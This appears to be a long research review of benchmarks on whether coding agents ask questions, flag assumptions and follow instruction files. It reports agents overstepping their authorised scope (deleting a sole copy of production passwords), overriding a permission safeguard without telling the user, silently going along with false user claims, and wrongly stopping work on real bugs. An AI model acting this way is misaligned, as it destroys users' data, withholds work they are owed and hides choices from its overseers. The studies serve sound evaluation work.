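Agents sometimes asked the imaginary users in Ji and colleagues' study for clarification. DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode asked in 1.7 percent of all runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 44.5 percent. The rate also varied with the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in OpenAI's own Codex but in only 10.5 percent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit tool for it, but they didn't test this. *Ambig-DS* used only OpenCode, so some of the agents' silence in its baseline may be due to the harness.

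*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports similar results from a much smaller experiment, which ran six scenarios three times each on 14 combinations of model and harness. In some scenarios, the user insisted on a claim that the repository's documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Gemini CLI, Google's harness, and in all six in OpenCode. By contrast, agents rarely took a shortcut and reported the job as finished. They may be better at admitting that work is incomplete than at contradicting a user, but there were too few runs per combination to be sure.

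Agents also ask about some gaps more readily than others. In UnderspecBench, questions became steadily more common as instructions became vaguer about which object to act on, but not as they became vaguer about what action to take. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the rate of questions fell from 63.1 to 49.6 percent at the vaguest level of action. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to an agent having an obvious question to ask when it finds three candidate branches, but not when the instruction is hazy.

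Two of the eight categories in *AGENTABSTAIN* allow a rough check of this idea. In one, a necessary detail is missing, as when the user asks the agent to send "the patient's record" without saying which patient. In the other, the requested action is ambiguous, as in "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. Models stopped on 36.9 to 76.1 percent of the tasks with a missing detail, but on only 22.0 to 66.9 percent of those with an ambiguous action, counting only pairs whose clear version the model had handled correctly. Sixteen of the 17 models did better on missing details. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model ran them once, so the differences between individual models mean little, but the pattern across models fits Ji and colleagues' account.

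Neither benchmark measures how often agents flag an assumption. Ji and colleagues classified final messages only when the agent hadn't acted. An agent that deleted a branch and reported "I assumed you meant this one" would therefore get the same result as one that deleted it and wrote "Done", even though only the first message tells the user what to restore. Liu and colleagues count a task as passed only if the agent refuses or asks, and they explicitly exclude an agent that acts while expressing doubt. An agent that archived the user's email, stated its assumption and offered to undo the change would fail.

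### How ordinary is the ambiguity?

All of these tasks contain a deliberate gap. Real columns usually have meaningful names, and real projects have tickets, earlier commits and coworkers that help clarify a request. Stoisser and colleagues removed these clues. They also rejected 37 of the 149 tasks they screened, some because the metric was still obvious or choosing another one wouldn't have mattered. Many of the details that users leave out are probably harmless for the same reasons. Stoisser and colleagues therefore present their rates as a diagnosis of how agents fail, not as an estimate of how often they fail.

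Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, selected more strongly for failure. They tested agents that operate a desktop computer on 30 tasks that invite unsafe assumptions, after refining the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably led agents to act on such assumptions. In one task, the user wants to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder holds two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without reading it, and the script deleted every file. The nine models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, acted on unsafe assumptions or guesses in 74.0 percent of the tasks on average. This rate is high partly because of how the tasks were selected.

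UnderspecBench is closer to practice, because Ji and colleagues based every task on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behaviour. But incidents are the cases that went wrong. Ji and colleagues also generated 31 of each task's 32 wordings by substituting phrases in a template, and people don't write requests that way.

For these reasons, agents probably guess wrong less often on ordinary requests, but that doesn't mean they flag assumptions more often. Two unexplained columns called val_1 and val_2 are a very obvious gap, and the agents still said almost nothing about them in a form the user could act on. Most gaps in a programming request, such as what a function should return for an empty list, are more like the missing metric, because the agent can fill them with a convention. In the metric tasks, the traces hardly ever mentioned the gap. Conventional choices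 suit users more often than random guesses would, so fewer of those unflagged assumptions should turn out to be material.

These benchmarks also don't include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as more likely to ask questions than its predecessors, so the newest agents may flag assumptions unprompted at a different rate.

The mix of tasks also differs from everyday use, since half of those in *Ambig-DS* and *AGENTABSTAIN* have a problem. If only ten of a user's 100 requests had a gap like the missing target, and GPT-5.4 behaved as it did with the conservative prompt, it would ask a question in about three of those ten and nearly four of the other 90, so about half of its questions would be unnecessary. With the permissive prompt, it would ask in about nine of the ten and 58 or 59 of the 90. A larger share of flags would likewise be unnecessary if fewer requests had a gap.

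## Does telling an agent to speak up change what it does?

Instructions can change how an agent handles missing information, sometimes dramatically. But no published experiment appears to isolate the effect of telling a coding agent to flag its assumptions while it works on software. Researchers have instead told agents to ask questions, to stay within stated limits, to stop if nothing needs fixing, or to report contradictions between files. Depending on the experiment, they measured whether the agent asked the user something, what it did to the files, or whether it told the user about a problem. An effect on one outcome may not carry over to the others, since an agent can ask more questions and still not mention the choices it made without asking.

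### Three ways to invite a question

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of an instruction to ask, in *Ambig-SWE*. They took the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each of which starts from a real GitHub issue, and told GPT-4o to summarize each issue so that it conveyed the general problem but left out details a coding agent would need to solve it. For example, one summary describes a method that fails on byte input in Python 3 but doesn't name the method.

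Agents running in OpenHands, an open-source harness, then received either the full issue or the summary, along with one of three prompts about asking questions. The neutral prompt told the agent to ask questions if anything was unclear and otherwise to go ahead. The moderate prompt told it to check carefully for missing details first, and to skip questions only when "absolutely sure" it had everything. The strong prompt said that success depended on having all the relevant details and even minor ambiguities could matter.

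Vijayvargiya and colleagues recorded whether the agent asked a question in its first three turns. The table restates their error rates as the share of issues on which the agent asked one, with summarised issues first in each cell and full issues second.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
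| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 reacted to the strong prompt as a user would hope, asking more questions about the summaries and fewer about the full issues. It told the two apart 89 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with the moderate prompt, at 84 percent, and the strong prompt mainly made it ask more unnecessary questions. Llama asked far more often when encouraged, but about as often on full issues as on summaries. DeepSeek asked less often as the prompts encouraged questions more strongly, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues call counterintuitive.

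Qwen never asked questions, whatever the wording. In a separate experiment, however, when explicitly told that the user was holding back details and that it should ask for them, Qwen asked roughly six questions per task, more than any other model. It seems to have followed a direct order to ask, but not instructions that left it to judge whether something was unclear. A model like Qwen might therefore follow "State your assumptions explicitly" in the Karpathy-inspired CLAUDE.md but ignore "If uncertain, ask", though nobody has tested this.

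The gaps in these summaries were also easy to spot. On average, a summary kept fewer than a fifth of the words in the original issue, so an agent could have guessed from the length alone that something was missing. Real vague issues tend to contain more technical detail, such as error messages and code. Agents probably do worse when an otherwise thorough request omits one decision, as the missing metrics in *Ambig-DS* suggest.

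### What "up to 74%" compares

The best-known number in *Ambig-SWE*, an improvement of "up to 74%" from interaction, comes from the experiment in which the prompt told the agent that details were missing and required it to ask. The agent didn't have to notice a gap or decide whether it was worth asking about, so the number doesn't measure the effect of any of the three invitations.

The 74 percent figure compares two groups of runs on the same summarised issues. In one, the agent worked alone. In the other, it could question GPT-4o, which played the user and had the full issue. The figure is the largest relative gain in the share of issues solved, equivalent to a model going from 20 percent alone to about 35 percent with GPT-4o's answers. It can't be a gain in percentage points, because no model solved 74 percent of the issues even with those answers.

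Asking the simulated user questions didn't fully make up for the text missing from the issues. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its performance on the full issues, while DeepSeek reached 59 percent and Llama 54 percent. Some of the help also had little to do with the user's intent. If asked, the simulated user would name the files that needed changing, which an agent can find by searching the repository. DeepSeek and Llama obtained file locations on about 30 percent of the issues, and DeepSeek solved 13.2 percent of those, compared with 4.6 percent of the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained file locations on only 12 percent, so they account for less of its gain.

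### Newer models that have to ask

The six models in *Ambig-SWE* date from 2024 and 2025, and more recent studies don't repeat its comparison of invitations. The closest study is *Ambig-DS*, in which warning agents against unnecessary questions also stopped them from asking many useful ones.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current models on 100 software projects based on paid jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The agent first questioned a simulated client, with explicit instructions to clarify critical details such as the program's inputs and outputs. It then had to build the software without further help. In a separate run that started from the same conversation, it answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5 percent on those questions, and its software passed every acceptance test on 67 of the 100 projects. Claude Opus 5 scored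 84.0 percent and passed every test on 63.

Across the nine models, understanding the client correlated strongly with delivering working software (0.89). Stronger models are probably better at both, so this doesn't prove that better questions led to better software. Every agent had to clarify, so the scores measure how well these models ask questions when required to. A model that does this well might still start coding straight away if it didn't have to ask.

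*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) evaluates how well models ask questions separately from how well they use the answers. Six models started with a vague idea for a game, small app or website, questioned a simulated user and wrote a requirements document. The models that clarified most effectively didn't necessarily write the best documents. Running the same model in a coding harness improved its questioning, but not the document it wrote afterwards. An agent told to state its assumptions could similarly identify a gap in conversation and then leave it out of the final text.

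Neither study lists the wording of the instruction among the things it varies. Another benchmark, *ClarEval* (2026), uses the system prompt to tell the agent to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous or lacks critical details. That makes sense for comparing models, but it doesn't show how much the instruction changes what the agent does.

### Spelling out the limits

Other experiments look at what the agent does to the user's files. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies harmless requests that an agent can complete without going beyond what the user authorised. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious junk and a file called ".env.old", which holds the only copy of the production passwords. An agent that deletes every file that looks old would destroy those passwords.

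Qu and colleagues wrote 76 such scenarios in two versions, identical except that one contained a block headed "Scope of consent" stating what the user had authorised. They ran both versions in Claude Code with its permission checks disabled. The open-weight model GLM-4.6 never overstepped with the block, but overstepped in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1 percent) without it. Without the block, the rate also rose from 3.9 to 15.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9 to 21.1 percent for MiniMax-M2.7.

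This measures what the agent does, not whether it flags its assumptions, since an admission in the final report wouldn't change the result. The block also works by removing the need for an assumption. If the prompt lists which files the agent may delete, the agent doesn't have to guess. That helps someone who can foresee the problem, but people usually ask an agent to state its assumptions because they can't list everything it might get wrong.

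The effect may also be much smaller in general. Qu and colleagues describe the 76 scenarios as a hand-picked pilot and treat the differences as an upper bound. When they also varied four other features of the scenarios, such as the style of the prompt and the number of distracting files, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points. The pilot results also varied with the random seed. Without the block, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1 percent of scenarios under one seed and 6.6 percent under another.

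The harness made a bigger difference. On the full set of 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1 percent in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to how the harnesses control actions, since OpenHands asks before it continues. A built-in pause may protect users better than an instruction to be careful, though it also interrupts them.

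### Permission to do nothing

An instruction can also make an agent question the request itself. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), a study led from ETH Zurich, gave agents 200 reports of bugs that the developers had already fixed in the code. Each request therefore rested on a false premise, and the right response was to leave the code alone, apart from any tests or documentation.

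They compared four prompts on two models. The figures give the share of tasks on which the agent correctly left the code alone.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or stop if there is nothing to fix | 80.5% | 88.5% |

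Telling the agent to reproduce the bug first made almost no difference to Claude and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Both improved only when the prompt also said that stopping was acceptable. In some runs, the agent found that the bug was gone and edited the code anyway, so the problem wasn't always that it failed to notice. More reasoning didn't help much either. GPT-5.4 mini's rate rose from 61.5 percent at low effort to 65.8 percent at the highest setting, a difference within the margin of error.

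In *Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are*, Doug Seven argues from this study that the models already had the ability but the framing of the task held them back. "Fix this bug" presupposes a bug, so he recommends asking the agent to evaluate whether any change is needed. He reports a rise from 24 to 77 percent for GPT-5.4 mini, while the paper reports 60.5 to 88.5 percent, but both increases are large.

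The argument is weaker for bugs that have been only partly fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues also prepared 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already applied a faulty patch, so the agent still had work to do. Permission to stop made Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini more likely to stop even when they shouldn't. Sonnet wrongly left the code unchanged on 70.7 percent of these tasks when given only the bug report, and on 81.3 percent when also given permission to stop. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77.3 to 93.6 percent.

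The agents still solved ordinary unfixed bugs about as often as before, so they hadn't become passive everywhere. They could tell an untouched bug from a fixed one but had trouble with the cases in between. An instruction to flag assumptions might likewise work well on obvious gaps but not on subtler ones.

*Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested prompts meant to catch a misreading of the task before GPT-5 or Claude changed any code, and found that they didn't fix the problem. One GPT-5 prompt, which relied on writing a test first, raised scores by 4 to 6 percentage points on three repositories but lowered them by 8 to 10 points on two with more complex test suites, where the extra steps used up the agent's budget. The number of tasks with what the paper calls "silent semantic failures" fell only from 19 to 16 out of 50.

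A user who adds "state your assumptions before coding" relies on a similar mechanism. If the agent has misread the request, its statement may just repeat the misreading, and these experiments had no user who could object. Like the work on fixed bugs, they measured the agent's changes to the code, not what it disclosed.

### When a rule settles the question

Agents may have less reason to speak up once an instruction tells them what to choose. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested three open-weight models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B) on 52 scenarios in which a stored memory about the user contradicted a skill file written by a developer. In one scenario, the memory records that the user deploys to api.legacy.com, the skill file requires api.v2.com, and the user asks only to start the deployment.

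In 89 percent of 1,383 runs, the model didn't disclose the contradiction. This figure needs careful interpretation because the set-up left little room for an explanation. When a model acted through a tool, it wrote no accompanying text in 98.8 percent of cases. Coding agents normally finish with a report, where they could mention the conflict. Pandey also classified the replies by looking for certain words, so the count could miss disclosures phrased in unexpected ways.

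In one condition, Pandey added a directive saying that skill files take "absolute and total precedence" over the user's memory. GPT-OSS-20B stopped to ask the user about a conflict between the two in 11 of about 155 runs with the directive, compared with 31 of about 155 without it. It went ahead but mentioned the conflict in five runs in each condition.

Some of that drop is reasonable, since a model with a rule for which source takes priority doesn't need to ask which deployment address to use. But the directive also applied to conflicts over permission. For example, the user's memory might forbid database migrations without approval while the skill file called for one immediately. Pandey found that GPT-OSS-20B followed the skill file in 28 percent of these conflicts before the directive and 90 percent after it, although the directive didn't mention permissions or safety. In most cases,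 the model didn't tell the user that it had overridden the safeguard.

The two Llama models instead disclosed the conflict slightly more often with the directive, in 22 runs rather than 15 for the smaller model and 7 rather than 3 for the larger. So the finding that a rule can reduce disclosure comes from only one fairly small model. The study measured both acting and flagging, but none of its conditions asked the models to report a conflict.

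### A rule with a request to report it

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) did include such a request, and its experiment comes closest of all these to testing a flagging instruction in a coding agent. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects with outdated instruction files. For example, the file might specify Python's "print" command for messages when all the existing code used a logging library. The agent had to add a feature, which required four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's.

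In half of the 320 runs, the user's own instruction file contained an extra sentence instructing the agent to follow the existing code when documentation and code conflicted, and to "point out each inconsistency" in its final reply. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol.

Codex named a conflict in 2 of 80 replies without the sentence telling it to speak up, and in all 80 with it. Claude went from 79 to 80. This is the best evidence so far that one line in an instruction file can get a current coding agent to always report a certain kind of problem that it almost never reported before.

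But besides asking for a report, the sentence told the agents to depart from the project's written instructions, and an agent that does so has something to explain even if nobody asks. Separating the two effects would take a third group of runs with only the request to report. A reply counted if it named any conflict, and each project had several, so 80 out of 80 doesn't mean that Codex reported every inconsistency. Because no project was free of conflicts, Xu and Wu couldn't measure how often the sentence leads agents to report conflicts that don't exist.

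A contradiction between two files is probably also easier to notice than an implicit assumption. The agent reads "use print" in one file, then reads code in the other that does something else. When an assumption follows a convention, the agent may read nothing that conflicts with it.

Without the sentence, Claude named the conflict in 79 runs, but 86 percent of its choices in those runs still followed the outdated file. One reply said the existing modules went against CLAUDE.md, but CLAUDE.md was wrong. Users who read that could correct the agent, but they would still have to undo its work. Codex without the sentence was worse for the user. It rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. With the sentence, neither agent rewrote existing code, and about nine in ten choices followed that code.

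### Labelling what the agent assumed

One study did have agents label their assumptions, though in mechanical engineering rather than software. *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release* (Yang and Wang, 2026) gave agents 50 written briefs for mechanical parts. The agents had to turn each brief into an exact specification of supports, forces and materials, which another program would use to design the part. Forty briefs were complete, seven left out something important, and three described problems the agent should refuse.

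The main agent, Codex with GPT-6.1-Sol, handled 44 of the 50 briefs correctly when it had to assume missing facts and couldn't ask about them. It delivered wrong specifications as finished for the other six. In five, it had guessed a missing fact, and in the sixth it had added a feature nobody requested. When it could question a simulated client who knew the intended answers, it got all 50 right, but it asked 59 questions, 45 of them about briefs that were already complete.

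In another condition without questions, the agent recorded the source of each value and labelled the ones it had assumed. These labels appeared in all eight specifications it got wrong, but also in most of the ones it got right, so an engineer using them to catch every error would have to check most of the correct work too. Labelling did not make the agent more accurate either. It handled 42 briefs correctly with the labels and 44 without.

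Yang and Wang then let the agent ask questions again, but only about values it had labelled as assumed. Questions fell from 59 to 6, with none about complete briefs, and correct results fell from 50 to 47. If the agent used the label as freely as before, it must not have asked about most of the assumptions it labelled. That usually did no harm, because most of its assumptions were right. In the three briefs it no longer got right, it had either failed to label the value that mattered or labelled it without getting the answer it needed.

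The restriction made little difference for Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. The agent asked seven questions without the restriction and five with it, and the number of correct briefs rose from 46 to 47. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Yang and Wang also decided themselves which briefs counted as correct. The simulated client was more helpful than most real ones, since it could supply the missing facts even when none of the agent's suggested answers fit.

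## Do agents follow the standing instructions in AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md?

Xu and Wu got Codex to report conflicts by adding one sentence to an instruction file, but they tested only that sentence, on small projects built for the test. Studies that test many rules find that agents follow most of the rules in their instruction files but skip a substantial minority. None of these studies reports how often agents follow a rule to state assumptions, so any estimate has to come from similar rules.

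### How the rules reach the model

The harness adds the instruction file to the text that the model reads, but nothing in the file checks whether the agent complies. Harnesses also differ in which files they load. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, mainly used a version of Claude Code that loaded the CLAUDE.md in the project's root folder at the start of each session and loaded CLAUDE.md files in subfolders only when the agent worked there. That version ignored AGENTS.md unless CLAUDE.md contained the line "@AGENTS.md". Codex and Gemini CLI read AGENTS.md without that line, according to IT Brew. So if a team puts "State your assumptions explicitly" only in AGENTS.md, a colleague's Claude Code agent may never receive the rule.

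Some set-ups don't load all the instructions at the start. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compares giving the agent the full file with giving it a hint about where to find relevant pages. A rule about assumptions probably needs to be loaded every time, because an agent that hasn't noticed a gap has no reason to look the rule up.

Once loaded, the rule can conflict with the system prompt or the user's request. In a pilot experiment for *Harness-IF*, a study led from ByteDance, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) put two incompatible rules in different places, gave the agent a task and recorded which rule it followed. In other runs they swapped the rules, so that a model's preference for one of them wouldn't decide the result. Across nine models and 889 runs in which the agent clearly followed one rule, rules in the system prompt, the project's instruction file and the user's request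 tied as the most likely to be followed. Rules in tool descriptions came next, and rules in skill descriptions came last.

The tie is an average over four conflicts about style, and only six of the nine models individually reproduced the full ordering. We can't use it to predict what an agent will do when the system prompt discourages questions and AGENTS.md requires them. But these results are a reason to put the Karpathy-inspired rules in CLAUDE.md rather than install them as a skill.

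### A marginal effect on what?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that context files, as researchers call these instruction files, had a marginal effect on how many tasks the agents solved but a clear effect on how they worked. IT Brew also reports on this ETH Zurich study, but says it found "only marginal effect on agent behavior", which is nearly the opposite of the paper's finding.

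Four models, running in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, attempted 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written instruction files, and 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects had no such files. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed the tests. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percent on average, while files written by a language model lowered it by 0.5 percent on SWE-bench Lite and 2 percent on the other tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the generated files significantly raised costs, by 20 to 23 percent.

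The agents cost more to run partly because they followed the instructions in the files. They ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used the projects' own tools more. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects whose files mention uv are also more likely to depend on it, which may partly explain the difference. Still, Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents ignoring instructions doesn't explain why the files didn't improve success.

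The experiment can't show whether instruction files help with incomplete requests, because many of the original bug reports were too vague to test and a language model rewrote them as detailed specifications.

### What agents did in real repositories

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, looked at rules that developers had written for their own projects. They collected 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 public repositories. They could check only about one in seven of the instructions they extracted:

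| Requirement | Instructions left | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Appears in an instruction file | 14,902 | |
| Is stated explicitly | 10,324 | Guidance that a reader has to infer |
| Describes a concrete action | 8,726 | Statements with nothing specific to do |
| Leaves evidence in files or commits | 6,552 | Rules such as "run the linter" |
| Has an accepted checking script | 4,123 | Rules for which no script passed validation |
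| Applies to at least one commit | 2,053 | Rules about file types that no commit touched |

One language model sorted the instructions, and another wrote scripts to check whether commits followed them. For each instruction, the second model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, one that followed the instruction and one that broke it. Voria and colleagues accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it. They then ran it on every real commit that touched a relevant type of file.

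On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8 percent of the commits to which it applied. Few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4 percent of them every time and 37.3 percent never, which leaves only 8.3 percent in between. These are the averages for the types with at least 40 instructions:

| Type of instruction | Instructions checked | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
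| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Build | 48 | 67.5% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

Most of the differences between instruction types are uncertain. Only the gap between implementation details and testing remained significant when Voria and colleagues left out instructions with few commits. Copilot averaged 66.0 percent, compared with 52.2 percent for Claude Code and 51.2 percent for Codex, but the agents worked in different repositories with different rules.

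The all-or-nothing pattern is partly due to small samples. Half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and about a quarter applied to just one, which can only give a rate of 0 or 100 percent. But even among instructions that applied to at least five commits, 86.2 percent were either always followed or never followed.

Faulty scripts may explain some of the rules that agents "never" followed. Voria and colleagues read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that only 67 implemented the instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file, such as a particular filename, as the requirement itself. A script with that mistake could fail every commit, even if agents followed the actual rule. Scripts can also overstate compliance, since 62.3 percent of them reported compliance when a commit contained nothing relevant to check.

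Voria and colleagues also had no commits to compare from the same agents working without the rule. An agent that always follows a naming convention may do so even without being told.

### Rules that go against habit

Huang and colleagues tried to find out whether agents follow rules because they were told to or would have done so anyway. They gave 12 models 60 coding tasks with several rounds of user instructions, and ran each task three times. Each task came with 25 to 35 rules, spread over the system prompt, tool descriptions, skill descriptions, project files and the user's messages. They scored 256 different rules separately, using the agent's messages, its changes to the files and the run logs.

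To find out what agents do by default, the researchers reran tasks on nine models without the rule. They labelled a rule as going against the default if at least five of the models acted against it. Where they lacked this evidence, they mostly relied on labels people had assigned earlier.

Overall compliance ranged from 72.1 percent for StepFun 3.5 to 85.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Every model did worse on rules that went against its default behavior, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. GPT-5.5, for example, followed 83.1 percent of all rules but 77.0 percent of these. A rule to flag assumptions almost certainly goes against default behavior, because the agents in *Ambig-DS* hardly ever flagged anything unprompted.

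A rule to state assumptions governs what the agent writes to the user, which Huang and colleagues call output control. Of the six families of rules they scored, this one had the lowest compliance, at 70.9 percent, compared with 82.6 percent for numerical limits. It came last for 11 of the 12 models. Compliance was 79.1 percent for rules in project files and 73.6 percent for rules in the system prompt, but different places held different rules, so this doesn't show that CLAUDE.md is a better place for a rule.

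The exact percentages depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.2 took part in about 87 percent of the verdicts. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample, the two models agreed on only 62.1 percent of the 116 verdicts they could compare, which is not much better than chance. The penalty for going against the defaults is more trustworthy, because it appeared for every model even in verdicts that relied only on fixed checks. It averaged 13.1 points in those verdicts, though the fixed checks covered a different mix of rules.

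### Long files and long sessions

Developers often keep instruction files short because they think agents overlook rules in long ones. McMillan tested this by telling Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", a rule that takes no judgment to follow. No agent added this comment without the rule, so wherever it appeared, the agent was following the file.

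Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule for 60.0 percent of functions when the file had 25 lines, 65.2 percent at 100 lines, 67.7 percent at 250 and 64.0 percent at 500. These differences could be due to chance. The rule's position in the file had no detectable effect either. Compliance was 64.1 percent when AGENTS.md banned comments of exactly this kind and 63.7 percent when it did not.

The longer files probably contained more rules as well as more text, but McMillan didn't vary the number of rules separately. Huang and colleagues gave every task roughly the same number, so neither study shows whether the number of rules matters. Gloaguen and colleagues found that file length had no significant effect on their results, which were mainly about whether agents solved their tasks.

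Compliance did fall as the agent wrote more code in a session. With each additional function, the odds that Sonnet would add the comment fell by about 5.6 percent. If that decline were steady, a compliance rate of 70 percent would drop to about 57 percent ten functions later, but the decline varied a lot between tasks. When the agent built an analytics dashboard, its compliance in component files fell from 98 percent for the first three functions to 14 percent for the last ones, while on a login system there was no overall decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test.

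Even so, the pattern matters for a rule about the final report, because the agent has to apply that rule after all its other work. But the agent writes the report only once, and it may follow one reminder at the end more easily than a rule it has to apply to 17 functions. Compliance was 83 and 84 percent on McMillan's two tasks that needed only about one function.

McMillan also found that Claude Opus 4.7 replied with a clarifying question instead of code in 38 of 150 sessions, although nobody was there to answer. It did so in 20 of the 50 sessions without an instruction file, but in only 18 of the 100 sessions with one. The files weren't about asking questions, but they may have contained answers to some of the agent's questions, or made the project look better specified than it was.

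### Why these checks miss an unstated assumption

Voria and colleagues sorted instructions into 19 categories, none of which covers what the agent tells the user. Their scripts could read the changed files, commit message and branch name, but not the agent's final report. Their study would therefore exclude a rule to state assumptions in that report for the same reason it excludes "run the linter". Both rules are explicit and describe something the agent can do, but the repository looks the same whether or not the agent complies.

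RepocomplianceBench, a benchmark that tests four agents on 106 issues, covers disclosure. Its rules come from projects' policies on contributions made with AI, so the disclosure is presumably that an AI was involved, and an agent could comply fully without stating any assumptions.

*Harness-IF* scores messages to the user, so it could cover a rule to state assumptions. But its examples concern matters such as the format, length and language of a reply, and it reports no separate score for disclosing assumptions. The full library of 642 rules, which Huang and colleagues plan to release, may contain such a rule.

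Compliance with an instruction to state assumptions would be difficult to score. Huang and colleagues leave a rule out of the score when the task gave the agent no opportunity to follow it. For most rules, a judge can tell from the run whether the agent had an opportunity. If a rule requires the agent to validate the project whenever it changes the configuration, the judge only has to check whether the configuration changed. For an instruction to state assumptions, the judge has to find choices that the agent may never have mentioned. If the judge misses such a choice, it counts as "no opportunity" and is left out of the score. A benchmark could then report high compliance for an agent that flags only the obvious gaps.

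The same problem limits what obedience can achieve, because an agent can't act on a condition it hasn't noticed. In *Harness-IF*, agents did slightly better on conditional rules than on outright commands (79.7 percent compared with 76.0 percent), so conditions aren't a problem in themselves. But suppose an agent notices half of the gaps in a request and follows a rule to flag them in 80 percent of those cases. It would flag only 40 percent of all the gaps. The rule might also make the agent look harder for gaps, but none of these studies measured that.

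Voria and colleagues advise developers to write one concrete behaviour per rule and to avoid qualifiers such as "when appropriate". "If uncertain, ask" contains such a qualifier. A stricter rule could require every commit message to list the agent's assumptions, or say "none" if there were none. A script could then detect an agent that left the list out, but not one that guessed but wrote "none".

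## Can a model list its own assumptions when a procedure requires it?

Models can list many of the assumptions in a piece of code when a procedure makes them go through it decision by decision, but they still miss many. In the most detailed test, the best result from models that hadn't helped write the answer key covered about two thirds of the known assumptions. About a third of the entries in those lists matched nothing in the key. The test used short, finished functions rather than an agent's work in a real project.

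### AssumptionMiner's audit

AssumptionMiner, the tool for which Wu defined implicit assumptions and their six categories, doesn't leave the model to decide whether an assumption is worth mentioning. It works in six steps:

1. A model writes code from the user's prompt.
2. A model receives the prompt and the finished code, and must list every design decision in the code that the prompt doesn't require. For each decision, it must name at least one realistic alternative.
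3. In the same reply, the model enters each decision in a fixed record, with fields for the category, description, alternatives, reason for the choice, confidence and severity.
4. A program links each record to lines of code. It looks for words from the record in the parts of the code where decisions of that kind usually appear.
5. The user sees the records next to the code and accepts, edits or rejects each one.
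6. If the user changes a record, a model rewrites only the linked lines, with five lines of context on either side.

The alternative field is probably the most useful to the user. For the login system that hashes passwords with MD5, it lists bcrypt, a much stronger method, so the user knows what to ask for instead.

To test revisions, Wu took the most severe record in each task and replaced its assumption with the first alternative listed. For the login system, the model rewrote the password hashing and left the session code unchanged. Over all 180 tasks, these targeted revisions changed less code than any other method, but only 83.3 percent of the results compiled. The result always compiled when a model edited the function as a whole or regenerated it. Most of the targeted revisions that failed to compile had broken code linked to another assumption. Wu didn't test whether the revised programs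 worked.

The links to the code are also unreliable. For 109 assumptions that two developers had checked, the default search found a good enough region of code 56.9 percent of the time. Having a model choose the lines raised this to 64.2 percent at best.

### Scoring one small list

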